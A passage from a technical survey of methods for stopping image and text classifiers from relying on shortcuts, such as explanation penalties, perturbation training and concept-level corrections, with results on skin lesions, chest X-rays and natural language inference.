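### Splitting a network's output in two

Rieger and colleagues built their penalty on **contextual decomposition**, an attribution method that gives a whole group of pixels a single score. It splits the output of every layer into a part β, which comes from the chosen pixels, and a part γ, which comes from everything else. The two parts always add up to the layer's actual output. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for common layers. A layer with weights *W* and a bias *b* multiplies each part by the weights and shares out the bias in proportion to the results:

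$$\beta' = W\beta + s\,b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + (1-s)\,b, \qquad s = \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}$$

The parts β and γ enter the layer, β′ and γ′ leave it, and *s* is the chosen pixels' share of the bias.

Most image networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here β becomes ReLU(β), and γ becomes the rest of the total.

Suppose a hidden unit receives one input from the patch and one from the lesion, both equal to 1, with weights of 3 and 1 and a bias of −2. Its output is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The patch accounts for three quarters of the weighted input, so it gets three quarters of the bias. The patch's part is therefore β = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the lesion's part is γ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both parts are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Repeating these steps up to the last layer gives the patch's contribution to each class score.

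Contextual decomposition can also detect reliance that the input gradient misses. If the weights were 1 for the patch and −3 for the lesion, with no bias, the total would be −2 and the ReLU would output zero. Making the patch slightly brighter would not change that output, so the gradient through this unit would be zero. Contextual decomposition would still assign ReLU(1) = 1 to the patch and −1 to the lesion.

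The penalty, called contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), compares these scores with targets that people supply:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \left\| \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \right\|_1$$

Here *S* is a group of pixels in image *i*, and *t* is the importance the group should have, which is zero for the patches.

Because the scores apply to groups, the penalty can also distinguish single pixels from combinations. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits whose classes each had their own colour in training, with the colours inverted in the test. Since recognising shape takes several pixels and colour only one, they penalised the contributions of individual pixels. CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, though the network still got most digits wrong. The input-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, and a third method, expected gradients, raised it only to 10%, the level of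 guessing.

### Computing cost

The input-gradient penalty requires a derivative of a derivative. Contextual decomposition needs only ordinary backpropagation, because its scores come from a forward calculation that takes about as much computation as running the network once. Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods. Their measurements on Decoy MNIST do not support this claim when CDEP is compared with the input-gradient penalty.

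| | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the training data | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| Peak GPU memory | 0.027 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.068 GB |

CDEP saves time when developers train only the last layers of a network, as Rieger and colleagues did for the skin images. They took VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and froze everything before its final fully connected layers. The values of β and γ that leave the frozen layers stay the same throughout training, and no derivatives have to pass through those layers. An input gradient, by contrast, has to be computed back to the pixels, which took so much memory with the skin images that the researchers could process only 16 at a time.

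### Penalising the patches or deleting them

The table shows results on test images, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of flagged lesions that are malignant with the share of malignant lesions that the network flags, and is low if either share is low.

| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
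| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training, patched images deleted | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best in every column, but it beat deleting the patched images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The standard deviations across the three runs were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1. If they were close to those limits, both differences would be about twice their standard errors, which is weak evidence from so few runs. Deletion needs no new training method. It removes almost 45% of the images but none of the cancers, and the network evidently learned little from the deleted images that it could not learn from the rest. Deletion would not work on Decoy MNIST, where every training image has a square.

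The patches also did less damage than one might expect, since ordinary training had an AUC only 0.01 to 0.02 below the best methods on images without patches. This is partly because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images. Doubling the predicted odds of cancer for every image without a patch keeps those images in the same order, so it doesn't affect their AUC, though it can change F1, which depends on the threshold.

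A high score on patched images also does not prove that a network uses the patch. Since half of the benign images are patched, the AUC on all images is roughly the average of two AUCs, one for patched benign images against cancers and one for unpatched benign images against cancers. The network trained without any patched images had an AUC of 0.93 on all images and 0.88 with only the unpatched benign images, so its AUC with only the patched ones must be about 2 × 0.93 − 0.88 = 0.98. It ranked nearly all the patched lesions as less suspicious than the cancers, although it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. The moles in these images are probably easy to classify for other reasons.

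The input-gradient penalty's poor result reflects its settings more than the method. Rieger and colleagues could not tune it widely because larger learning rates made the loss overflow and larger batches did not fit in memory. The penalty disappears as its weight λ approaches zero, so a well-tuned version should not do much worse than ordinary training. On Decoy MNIST, where tuning was easier, it reached 99.0%, compared with 97.2% for CDEP.

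The masks left another shortcut in place, the ruler that doctors often lay next to a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a rough count, rulers or other measures appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. The networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use them.

### A different ranking

Heo and colleagues used the same images and masks three years later but measured accuracy separately for three groups. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column averages the lowest group accuracy from each run, so it can be lower than every group's average.

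| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

CDEP and the input-gradient penalty were about equal on the worst group, and the standard deviation for the input-gradient penalty was 7.4 points. Heo and colleagues nevertheless write that CDEP failed to surpass the input-gradient penalty. CDEP's reported average accuracy was lower, at 73.4% against 76.4%, but its three group accuracies average 77.7%, so the 73.4% may be an error.

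Both penalties improved performance on the worst group by reducing one kind of error but increasing another. The test set contained about 340 cancers and 1,450 benign lesions without patches. Compared with ordinary training, CDEP would have raised about 235 fewer false alarms but missed about 60 more cancers, which could be a bad trade in a clinic.

Raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant has the same effect. The average of the accuracies on cancers and on benign lesions without patches is 67.8% for ordinary training, 65.2% for the input-gradient penalty and 67.2% for CDEP. By this measure, neither penalty made the network better at telling the two kinds of lesion apart. Raising the ordinary network's threshold until both accuracies were equal might have given about 68% on each. Heo and colleagues' tables do not include that comparison, which would show how much the masks contributed.

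The studies also used different networks. Heo and colleagues trained a small one from scratch, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, whereas Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, which had already learned useful features from ImageNet. Each study also tuned one penalty more than the other. Rieger and colleagues hardly tuned the input-gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues tried four values of λ for both penalties, but adjusted weight decay only for the input-gradient penalty, which depends on it. These comparisons therefore don't show which penalty is better.

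### Flat at the training images but not between them

The input-gradient penalty depends on weight decay because a network's output can be flat at every training image and still change in between. An ordinary ReLU network needs only two hidden units for this. Let *x* be a masked feature that is 0 when the patch is absent and 1 when it is present, and suppose the network adds

$$g(x) = 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.2) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

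to its score for "benign". The slope is zero at *x* = 0, where both units are off, and also at *x* = 1, where they are both on and cancel out. The input-gradient penalty is therefore zero for every training image. Yet *g* rises from 0 to 3 between the two values, which multiplies the odds of a benign lesion by 20. (Contextual decomposition would give the feature a score of 3 at *x* = 1, so this particular function would not escape CDEP.)

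Smaller weights would make the rise smaller. Heo and colleagues derived a general version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Even if the gradient for the masked features is zero at the training points, changing those features can still change the output by an amount proportional to the size of the change and to the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

### Training against changes to the masked region

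Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the masked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway. With *m* as the mask, ε as the change to each pixel and κ as the largest change allowed, the loss for one image is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel's change is multiplied by its mask value, so pixels outside the mask stay as they are. The second term is the loss under the most damaging change. Finding that change exactly is usually too hard, so they tried three approximations:

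- **Random noise** adds random changes to the masked pixels and averages the loss.
- **Gradient search** starts from the image and takes seven steps, each of which changes the masked pixels in the direction that raises the loss. It can get stuck before it finds the worst change.
- **Interval bounds** calculate the lowest and highest value that every unit could take for any allowed change. The network then trains on the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others.

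Interval bounds never underestimate the worst case, but they can greatly overestimate it. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

Training on a range of changes constrains the function between the training images as well as at them. In the paper's Gaussian-process model, the masked feature's remaining influence is limited by how far any input can be from the nearest one on which training achieved a low loss. More thorough training shrinks that distance, so the functions don't have to be as smooth to keep that influence small.

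The approach has trouble when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with *D* irrelevant features, each exactly equal to the label in training, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance 1/*K*. If training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the best weights are

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ for each feature}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

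With *K* = 10, the relevant feature gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant feature, and 1% when there are 1,000. Noise hides the label in any one of those 1,000 features but largely cancels out in their average, so the model can still infer the label from them. This calculation applies to random noise. A worst-case change could shift all the features together, but searching for it becomes harder as the number of features grows.

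### Harder digits and diseased leaves

Heo and colleagues also tested the methods on two datasets where the mask covers a much larger area. Their version of the decoy digits places a coloured panel next to each digit, so half of the image is irrelevant, and the two halves swap places at random. The panel's colour identifies the digit in the training images but indicates a different digit in the validation and test images.

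The other dataset consists of photographs of plant leaves, about half of them infected with Cercospora leaf spot, which causes dark spots. Earlier research had found that networks used the nutrient material behind the leaves instead of the spots. The masks cover this background. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average colour.

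The table gives worst-group accuracy. For the digits and leaves, each label is a group.

| Training method | Skin lesions | Harder digits | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 10.5% | 54.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 60.2% | 46.2% | 68.2% |
| CDEP | 60.9% | 10.0% | 54.2% |
| Random noise | 55.2% | 19.5% | 64.5% |
| Gradient search | 64.4% | 51.4% | 78.5% |
| Interval bounds | 64.2% | 47.6% | 73.8% |
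| Gradient search and input-gradient penalty | 67.5% | 95.8% | 76.7% |
| Interval bounds and input-gradient penalty | 65.2% | 95.0% | 80.1% |

On these two datasets, the input-gradient penalty clearly did better than CDEP, although CDEP's result on the leaves had a standard deviation of 24.7 points between runs. Combining the input-gradient penalty with training on perturbed images helped most on the digits, where it roughly doubled worst-group accuracy.

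To explain this, the researchers measured how strongly the digit networks responded to each half of the image. For the network trained with the penalty alone, the typical gradient in the irrelevant half was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient in the half with the digit. The penalty had weakened the network's response to the whole image, including the digit. With interval bounds, the gradient in the irrelevant half was much larger, at 6.7, but only 5% of the gradient in the digit half. That network used the digit well but didn't fully ignore the irrelevant half. The combined method kept the gradient in the irrelevant half low, both in absolute terms and relative to the digit half.

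Both the gradient search and the penalty were necessary. Average accuracy on the digits was 96.9% with well-chosen settings, but it was 75.5% when the researchers made the penalty extremely weak, and 59.5% when they kept the penalty but allowed only minute changes to the pixels.

Gradient search alone did slightly better than the combination on the leaves. The leaf test favours these methods, because it changes exactly the pixels they changed in training. But a test with strong random noise in the background gave a similar ordering. Worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the input-gradient penalty and 50.8% for the penalty with gradient search.

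The gains were smaller on the skin lesions. The best combination correctly classified 69.6% of benign lesions without patches and 70.4% of cancers. The average of 70.0% was about two points above ordinary training. It also took seven times as long to train.

Some of these networks still depended on the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for gradient search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds. The drops varied widely between runs, and the flat colour that replaced the patches could have caused part of them.

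A fourth test started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and used six ImageNet classes from a collection with masks for irrelevant regions. The input-gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. When the researchers added noise to the irrelevant regions, accuracy was 82.2% with the input-gradient penalty and 87.5% with ordinary training. The penalty with gradient search reached 94.6% without noise and 93.8% with it.

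### Two classifiers with separate heatmaps

Besides Ghitu and colleagues' method, later research includes *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which adapts the idea of guiding a model's explanations for use in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. It replaces input gradients with relevance maps, which pass a prediction's score back through the layers, on the grounds that these are more stable and faithful.

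*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) describes a method that needs no masks. Each image needs a label for its shortcut, such as "land" or "water", but nobody has to mark where the shortcut is. The method trains two classifiers at once, one for the class label and one for the shortcut. For each image, both produce a heatmap with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a network's last convolutional layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. An extra loss is larger when the two heatmaps are more similar, which pushes the first classifier away from regions that the second one uses. Treating the heatmap weights as constants avoids second derivatives, but training still takes about twice as long as usual because there are two networks.

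The paper compares several measures of similarity between heatmaps. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the measure the paper highlights most, which is based on the mean absolute difference. Spawrious is a set of AI-generated pictures of dog breeds against different backgrounds.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
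| CelebA | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% |

Much of eX2L's gain over ordinary training probably comes from drawing training images equally from every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label when all combinations of the two are available. In preliminary tests without this balancing, worst-group accuracy on validation images fell from 85.7% to 53.4% on Waterbirds and from 66.4% to 5.4% on Coloured MNIST. The Coloured MNIST result is hard to explain any other way, because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels and no heatmap can separate them. The tests did not include ordinary training with balanced groups, which would show what the heatmaps add. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 88.0% on Waterbirds just by weighting the groups equally, although with different settings.

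The hard version of Spawrious is better evidence for the heatmaps. Each breed appears with only two backgrounds in training and with other backgrounds in testing, so sampling cannot balance all the combinations of breed and background. eX2L beat group DRO there by 11.9 points, but the standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points, and the four other similarity measures gave results between 38.0% and 64.3%. With a stronger network, ConvNeXt, the lead over group DRO shrank to 2.8 points.

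Medina and colleagues did not test eX2L on skin lesions. Balanced sampling would not be enough there, because the archive has no malignant lesions with patches. The heatmaps might help, since a patch and a lesion occupy different parts of the image. But half of the benign images and all of the malignant ones have no patch for the second classifier to highlight. If its heatmap fell on the lesion in those images, the penalty would also discourage the first classifier from using the lesion.

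## Chest X-rays with expert-drawn masks

The tests of explanation penalties on digits and skin lesions mostly measured accuracy, which cannot show whether the networks that generalise best also have attributions in the right place. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) measured both generalisation and where the attributions fell. Viviano and colleagues expected the two to improve together, but on real X-rays these measures often did not.

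### Three tasks with a shortcut that reverses

In each task, the shortcut pointed one way in the training images and the opposite way in the validation and test images.

In the simplest task, the network had to tell whether an artificial picture contained one cross or two. Every picture also had a small box in a bottom corner. In training, the box was on the left when there was one cross and on the right when there were two. At test time the sides were swapped, so a network that used only the box would have an AUC of 0. The masks marked the crosses as relevant.

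In the hospital task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, and at test time 90% came from the NIH. The researchers included both classes and both hospitals in equal numbers, so the healthy patients were split the other way round. A rule that predicted an enlarged heart for every PadChest X-ray would therefore have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9 on the training mix and 0.1 on the test mix. For this task, the researchers used a circular mask instead of expert-drawn ones. It excluded the edges of the image because earlier models had often relied on the shoulders.

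In the view task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and experts had drawn boxes around the affected areas. The shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images were taken from one direction, and at test time 90% were taken from the opposite direction.

Viviano and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network in the ordinary way and with five methods that use masks:

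- **Masked images:** They shuffled the pixels outside the mask in every training image, then tested the network on complete images.
- **ActDiff:** The network sees the complete image and a shuffled copy. An extra loss, λ‖*o*(*x*<sub>masked</sub>) − *o*(*x*)‖, grows with the distance between its internal representations *o* of the two.
- **Adversarial training:** A second network tries to tell the two representations apart, and the first learns to prevent this.
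- **GradMask:** This penalises the gradient outside the mask of the difference between the two class scores.
- **The penalty by Ross and colleagues:** With two classes, its gradient equals GradMask's multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, apart from the sign.

### Measuring overlap with the mask

To score an attribution map, the researchers kept its highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contained. They then divided the number of kept pixels inside the mask by the number of pixels that were kept, in the mask, or both, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). If a share *s* of the kept pixels falls inside the mask, the IoU is *s*/(2 − *s*), so a map with half of them inside scores 0.33.

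A random map would score 0.33 if the mask covered half the image, but about 0.05 if it covered a tenth. Scores for the large circle and the small pneumonia boxes are therefore not comparable.

Viviano and colleagues repeated the measurement with three attribution methods. Besides input gradients, they used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and occlusion, which blanks out one square of a 15 × 15 grid at a time and records how much the output changes.

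### Better maps without better predictions

In the artificial task, attribution and generalisation mostly improved together. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of about 0 on the reversed images. ActDiff and adversarial training solved the task and moved the attributions away from the box. The two gradient penalties also stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best results. One exception was the network trained on masked images, which generalised well although its maps still highlighted the box.

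The table gives averages over ten runs for the two X-ray tasks.

| Method | Hospital: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion | View: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
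| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93, so the correlation lowered its AUC by 0.23. Training on masked images recovered the most of this loss on average, but its overlap was slightly lower than that of ordinary training on both measures in the table. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. GradMask and ActDiff improved both the AUC and the overlap, but the gains in AUC were small.

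The view task separates the two more clearly. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell by all three measures. (The paper's text describes a minor increase at one point, but its table shows a decrease.) GradMask had the best overlap by input gradient, yet its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Its overlap by occlusion was the same as that of ordinary training. GradMask's maps improved mainly by the measure closest to what the penalty trains, which suggests that the network may still have relied on the same regions.

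When disease and hospital were not correlated, GradMask still raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but raised the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. In the view task without a correlation, none of the five methods beat ordinary training, and ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

### Shortcuts inside the mask

One explanation Viviano and colleagues offered is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned from pixels inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. The saliency map then highlights irrelevant regions even if the network learned nothing from them. This could explain why networks trained on masked images generalised better without producing better maps.

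The opposite can happen when the shortcut lies inside the mask. The average X-rays for the two directions differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network could recognise the direction from the lungs alone. The circle in the hospital task had the same weakness. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter. A network could guess the hospital from the brightness inside the lungs. Its attributions would fall entirely within the mask and its overlap could be perfect, but it would fail when the sick patients came from the other hospital. A penalty on the area outside the mask would not prevent this.

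### How much depended on the settings

The results are weaker evidence about the individual penalties than about attribution maps. The researchers tuned each penalty's weight between 0.0001 and 10. For the penalty by Ross and colleagues, they selected 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, in both X-ray tasks. Ross and colleagues had usually used 1,000. With a weight of 0.0001, training was probably close to ordinary training, so the AUC of 0.57 in the hospital task may be due more to the different learning rate, or to chance, than to the penalty.

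ActDiff's large gain in the view task has a similar problem. In a wider search, the researchers found that a weight of about 10<sup>−12</sup> gave an AUC of 0.71. They suggested that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the masks are small. But such a weight adds almost nothing to the loss, so something else probably caused the gain, possibly the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training. The comparison still shows that a network can generalise much better without its maps improving, but it doesn't show that the masks were responsible.

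The validation data had the same reversed correlation as the test data, so the researchers could choose settings that worked after the shift, which developers often can't do. When they gave the validation data the same correlation as the training data and fixed the penalty weights at 1, ActDiff's AUC in the view task was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. In the hospital task, GradMask still reached 0.74 and masked images 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, which developers can do without knowing what the shortcut is.

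The training sets were small (5,542 images in the hospital task and 2,696 in the view task), and few real shifts reverse a correlation from 90% to 10%. The researchers called for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that attribution quality and generalisation are unrelated. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports a similar result for text classifiers, whose gains under new conditions did not depend on their attributions more closely matching the words people considered relevant.

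### Localisation and faithfulness

Overlap with a mask measures localisation (whether a map highlights the region an expert would choose), not faithfulness (whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction). In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They trained a ResNet-50 with an extra loss that rewards consistency between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of an image and of a flipped or cropped copy. The loss used no tumour masks.

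The heatmap's highest point fell on the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the most highlighted pixels first and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. The new heatmaps scored worse on this test. They scored better when the researchers started from a baseline image and restored the most highlighted pixels first, and the same when they removed whole regions.

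Both networks were more than 94% accurate on pituitary tumours, but the heatmap's highest point fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. The networks may have used something else, since earlier research had shown that other parts of these scans predict the tumour type, or the heatmaps may have been wrong. Akter and colleagues used only one dataset and one random seed, and did not test the networks under a distribution shift.

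Larger models don't remove the ambiguity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 models on three datasets with masks. Larger models usually localised no better than smaller ones, and some predicted well with localisation close to zero.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Saliency maps had helped DeGrave and colleagues find shortcuts in COVID-19 models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone detect a shortcut they did not already suspect.

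The researchers added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to test images from other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if the prediction switched to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of these images, and as sound if this happened for fewer than 10% with each of the three shortcuts.

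Saliency maps highlighted a visible tag whether or not the network relied on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, input gradients scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not. For dogs, the networks that did not rely on the tag scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. Someone who saw only the map could not have told which network relied on the tag. The maps also did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

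In a separate study, 200 people rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The researchers told some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
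| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

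### Comparing explanations across a dataset

Researchers who use attributions to find shortcuts have also moved away from inspecting one map at a time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) groups images by how a network processes them, then has an expert look at the unusual groups. In skin lesion images, grouping the saliency maps revealed a black circle from the microscope, which always appears in about the same place, but not rulers, whose position varies. Rulers formed a group when the researchers compared attributions for the network's internal features, which respond to a ruler wherever it is.

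This also worked for a shortcut that had no specific location in the image. Pahde and colleagues brightened some of the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the brightened images formed a clear group. But a shortcut that affects many examples may not look unusual. In recordings of heart activity, half of the examples in one class contained artificial noise, and the network's use of that noise looked normal. The researchers had to divide the class into typical patterns and examine each one.

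These results do not fully answer Adebayo and colleagues. Pahde and colleagues had inserted several of the shortcuts themselves and knew others from earlier research, so they knew what to look for. A stricter test would give the groups to experts who did not know about the shortcuts in advance.

Other methods replace part of the visual inspection with statistics. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses correlations between attributions across a dataset to locate regions linked to a sensitive attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several shortcuts whose positions vary between images.

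### Correcting a concept instead of a region

When a shortcut has no location, developers can try to correct the network's internal representation of it. They collect images with and without the shortcut and fit a linear classifier to the network's activations *a*(*x*). The classifier's weights give a direction *h*, called a concept activation vector. The product *h* · *a*(*x*) measures how strongly the concept is present in an image, and the network's reliance on it is

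$$\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot h$$

which is how much the class score *f* would change if the activations moved in that direction. The concept scores in the user study came from the share of images for which this number was positive.

A penalty on this number works like the one on input gradients, but it needs only a label for whether each image contains the shortcut. Another option, which needs no further training, is to remove the component along *h* whenever the network makes a prediction. In the experiment with brightened X-rays, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 81% accurate on unaltered test images and 42% when every class contained the shortcut. Removing the component from all images lowered accuracy on unaltered ones to 72%, because the direction also carried useful information. Removing it only from images that seemed to contain the shortcut gave 81% on unaltered images and 76% on altered ones.

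For shortcuts confined to one part of the image, the better penalty depended on the network. Pahde and colleagues found that the input-gradient penalty worked best for a timestamp in VGG16, while the concept penalty worked best in every case in ResNet-50. In the main comparison, the input-gradient penalty used exact masks, which were available because the researchers had inserted the shortcuts themselves.

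A concept direction can itself reflect a spurious correlation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can recognise a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. If most rulers in an image collection appear next to cancers, the direction for "ruler" may partly represent cancer, and removing it would also remove evidence of the disease. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) steers a network towards directions for clinically meaningful concepts instead of removing unwanted ones. It learns these directions from a small labelled set.

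### Deleting concepts from a model

A concept bottleneck model makes these corrections easier to specify. It scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "lake", then predicts the label from those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark the unwanted concepts in two such models. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

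| Correction | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Delete them and retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Delete them and retrain with new weights | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| The same, with altered images | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting the concepts made the second model worse, perhaps because it had only 10 to 30 concepts, with background concepts in place of many useful ones. When the researchers retrained it in the usual way, "water" replaced "beach" and "lake", and "bamboo" replaced "forest".

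To prevent this, Enouen and Galhotra used the scores for the deleted concepts to reweight the training images. They shuffled the labels to break the link between concepts and labels, then trained a classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. If the classifier gives an example probability η of being shuffled, the example's weight is η/(1 − η). With perfect concept scores for the background, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15, because such images make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but would make up 17.2% if label and background were independent. A landbird on land would get a weight of 0.78. They also mixed pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights.

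The results for the second model varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the full method. On skin lesions, where a language model rather than people marked the concepts, the full method raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, only a little better than guessing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) instead tests which concepts to correct, by changing their scores and checking whether the prediction flips.

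*S²COPE* (2026) applied a concept-level correction to the coloured patches in skin images. Its model produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without anyone naming the patches, although the researchers used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter out. They then retrained the classifier on the remaining images. Inserting a patch changed the prediction for 74.9% of the cancers the classifier had recognised before the correction, and still did so for 59.9% afterwards.

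## Sentence pairs, reviews and language models

A shortcut in text can be a resemblance between two sentences rather than any one word. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). MultiNLI, one of the datasets on which Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, is a common training set for this task.

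McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This prediction is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It is wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words as the first premise.

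MultiNLI has few training examples that would push a model to learn anything better than this rule. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. About half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a separate rule about negation.

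### Accuracy when shared words mislead

To find out whether models followed the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but implies it in only half of the pairs. HANS tests three versions of the rule:

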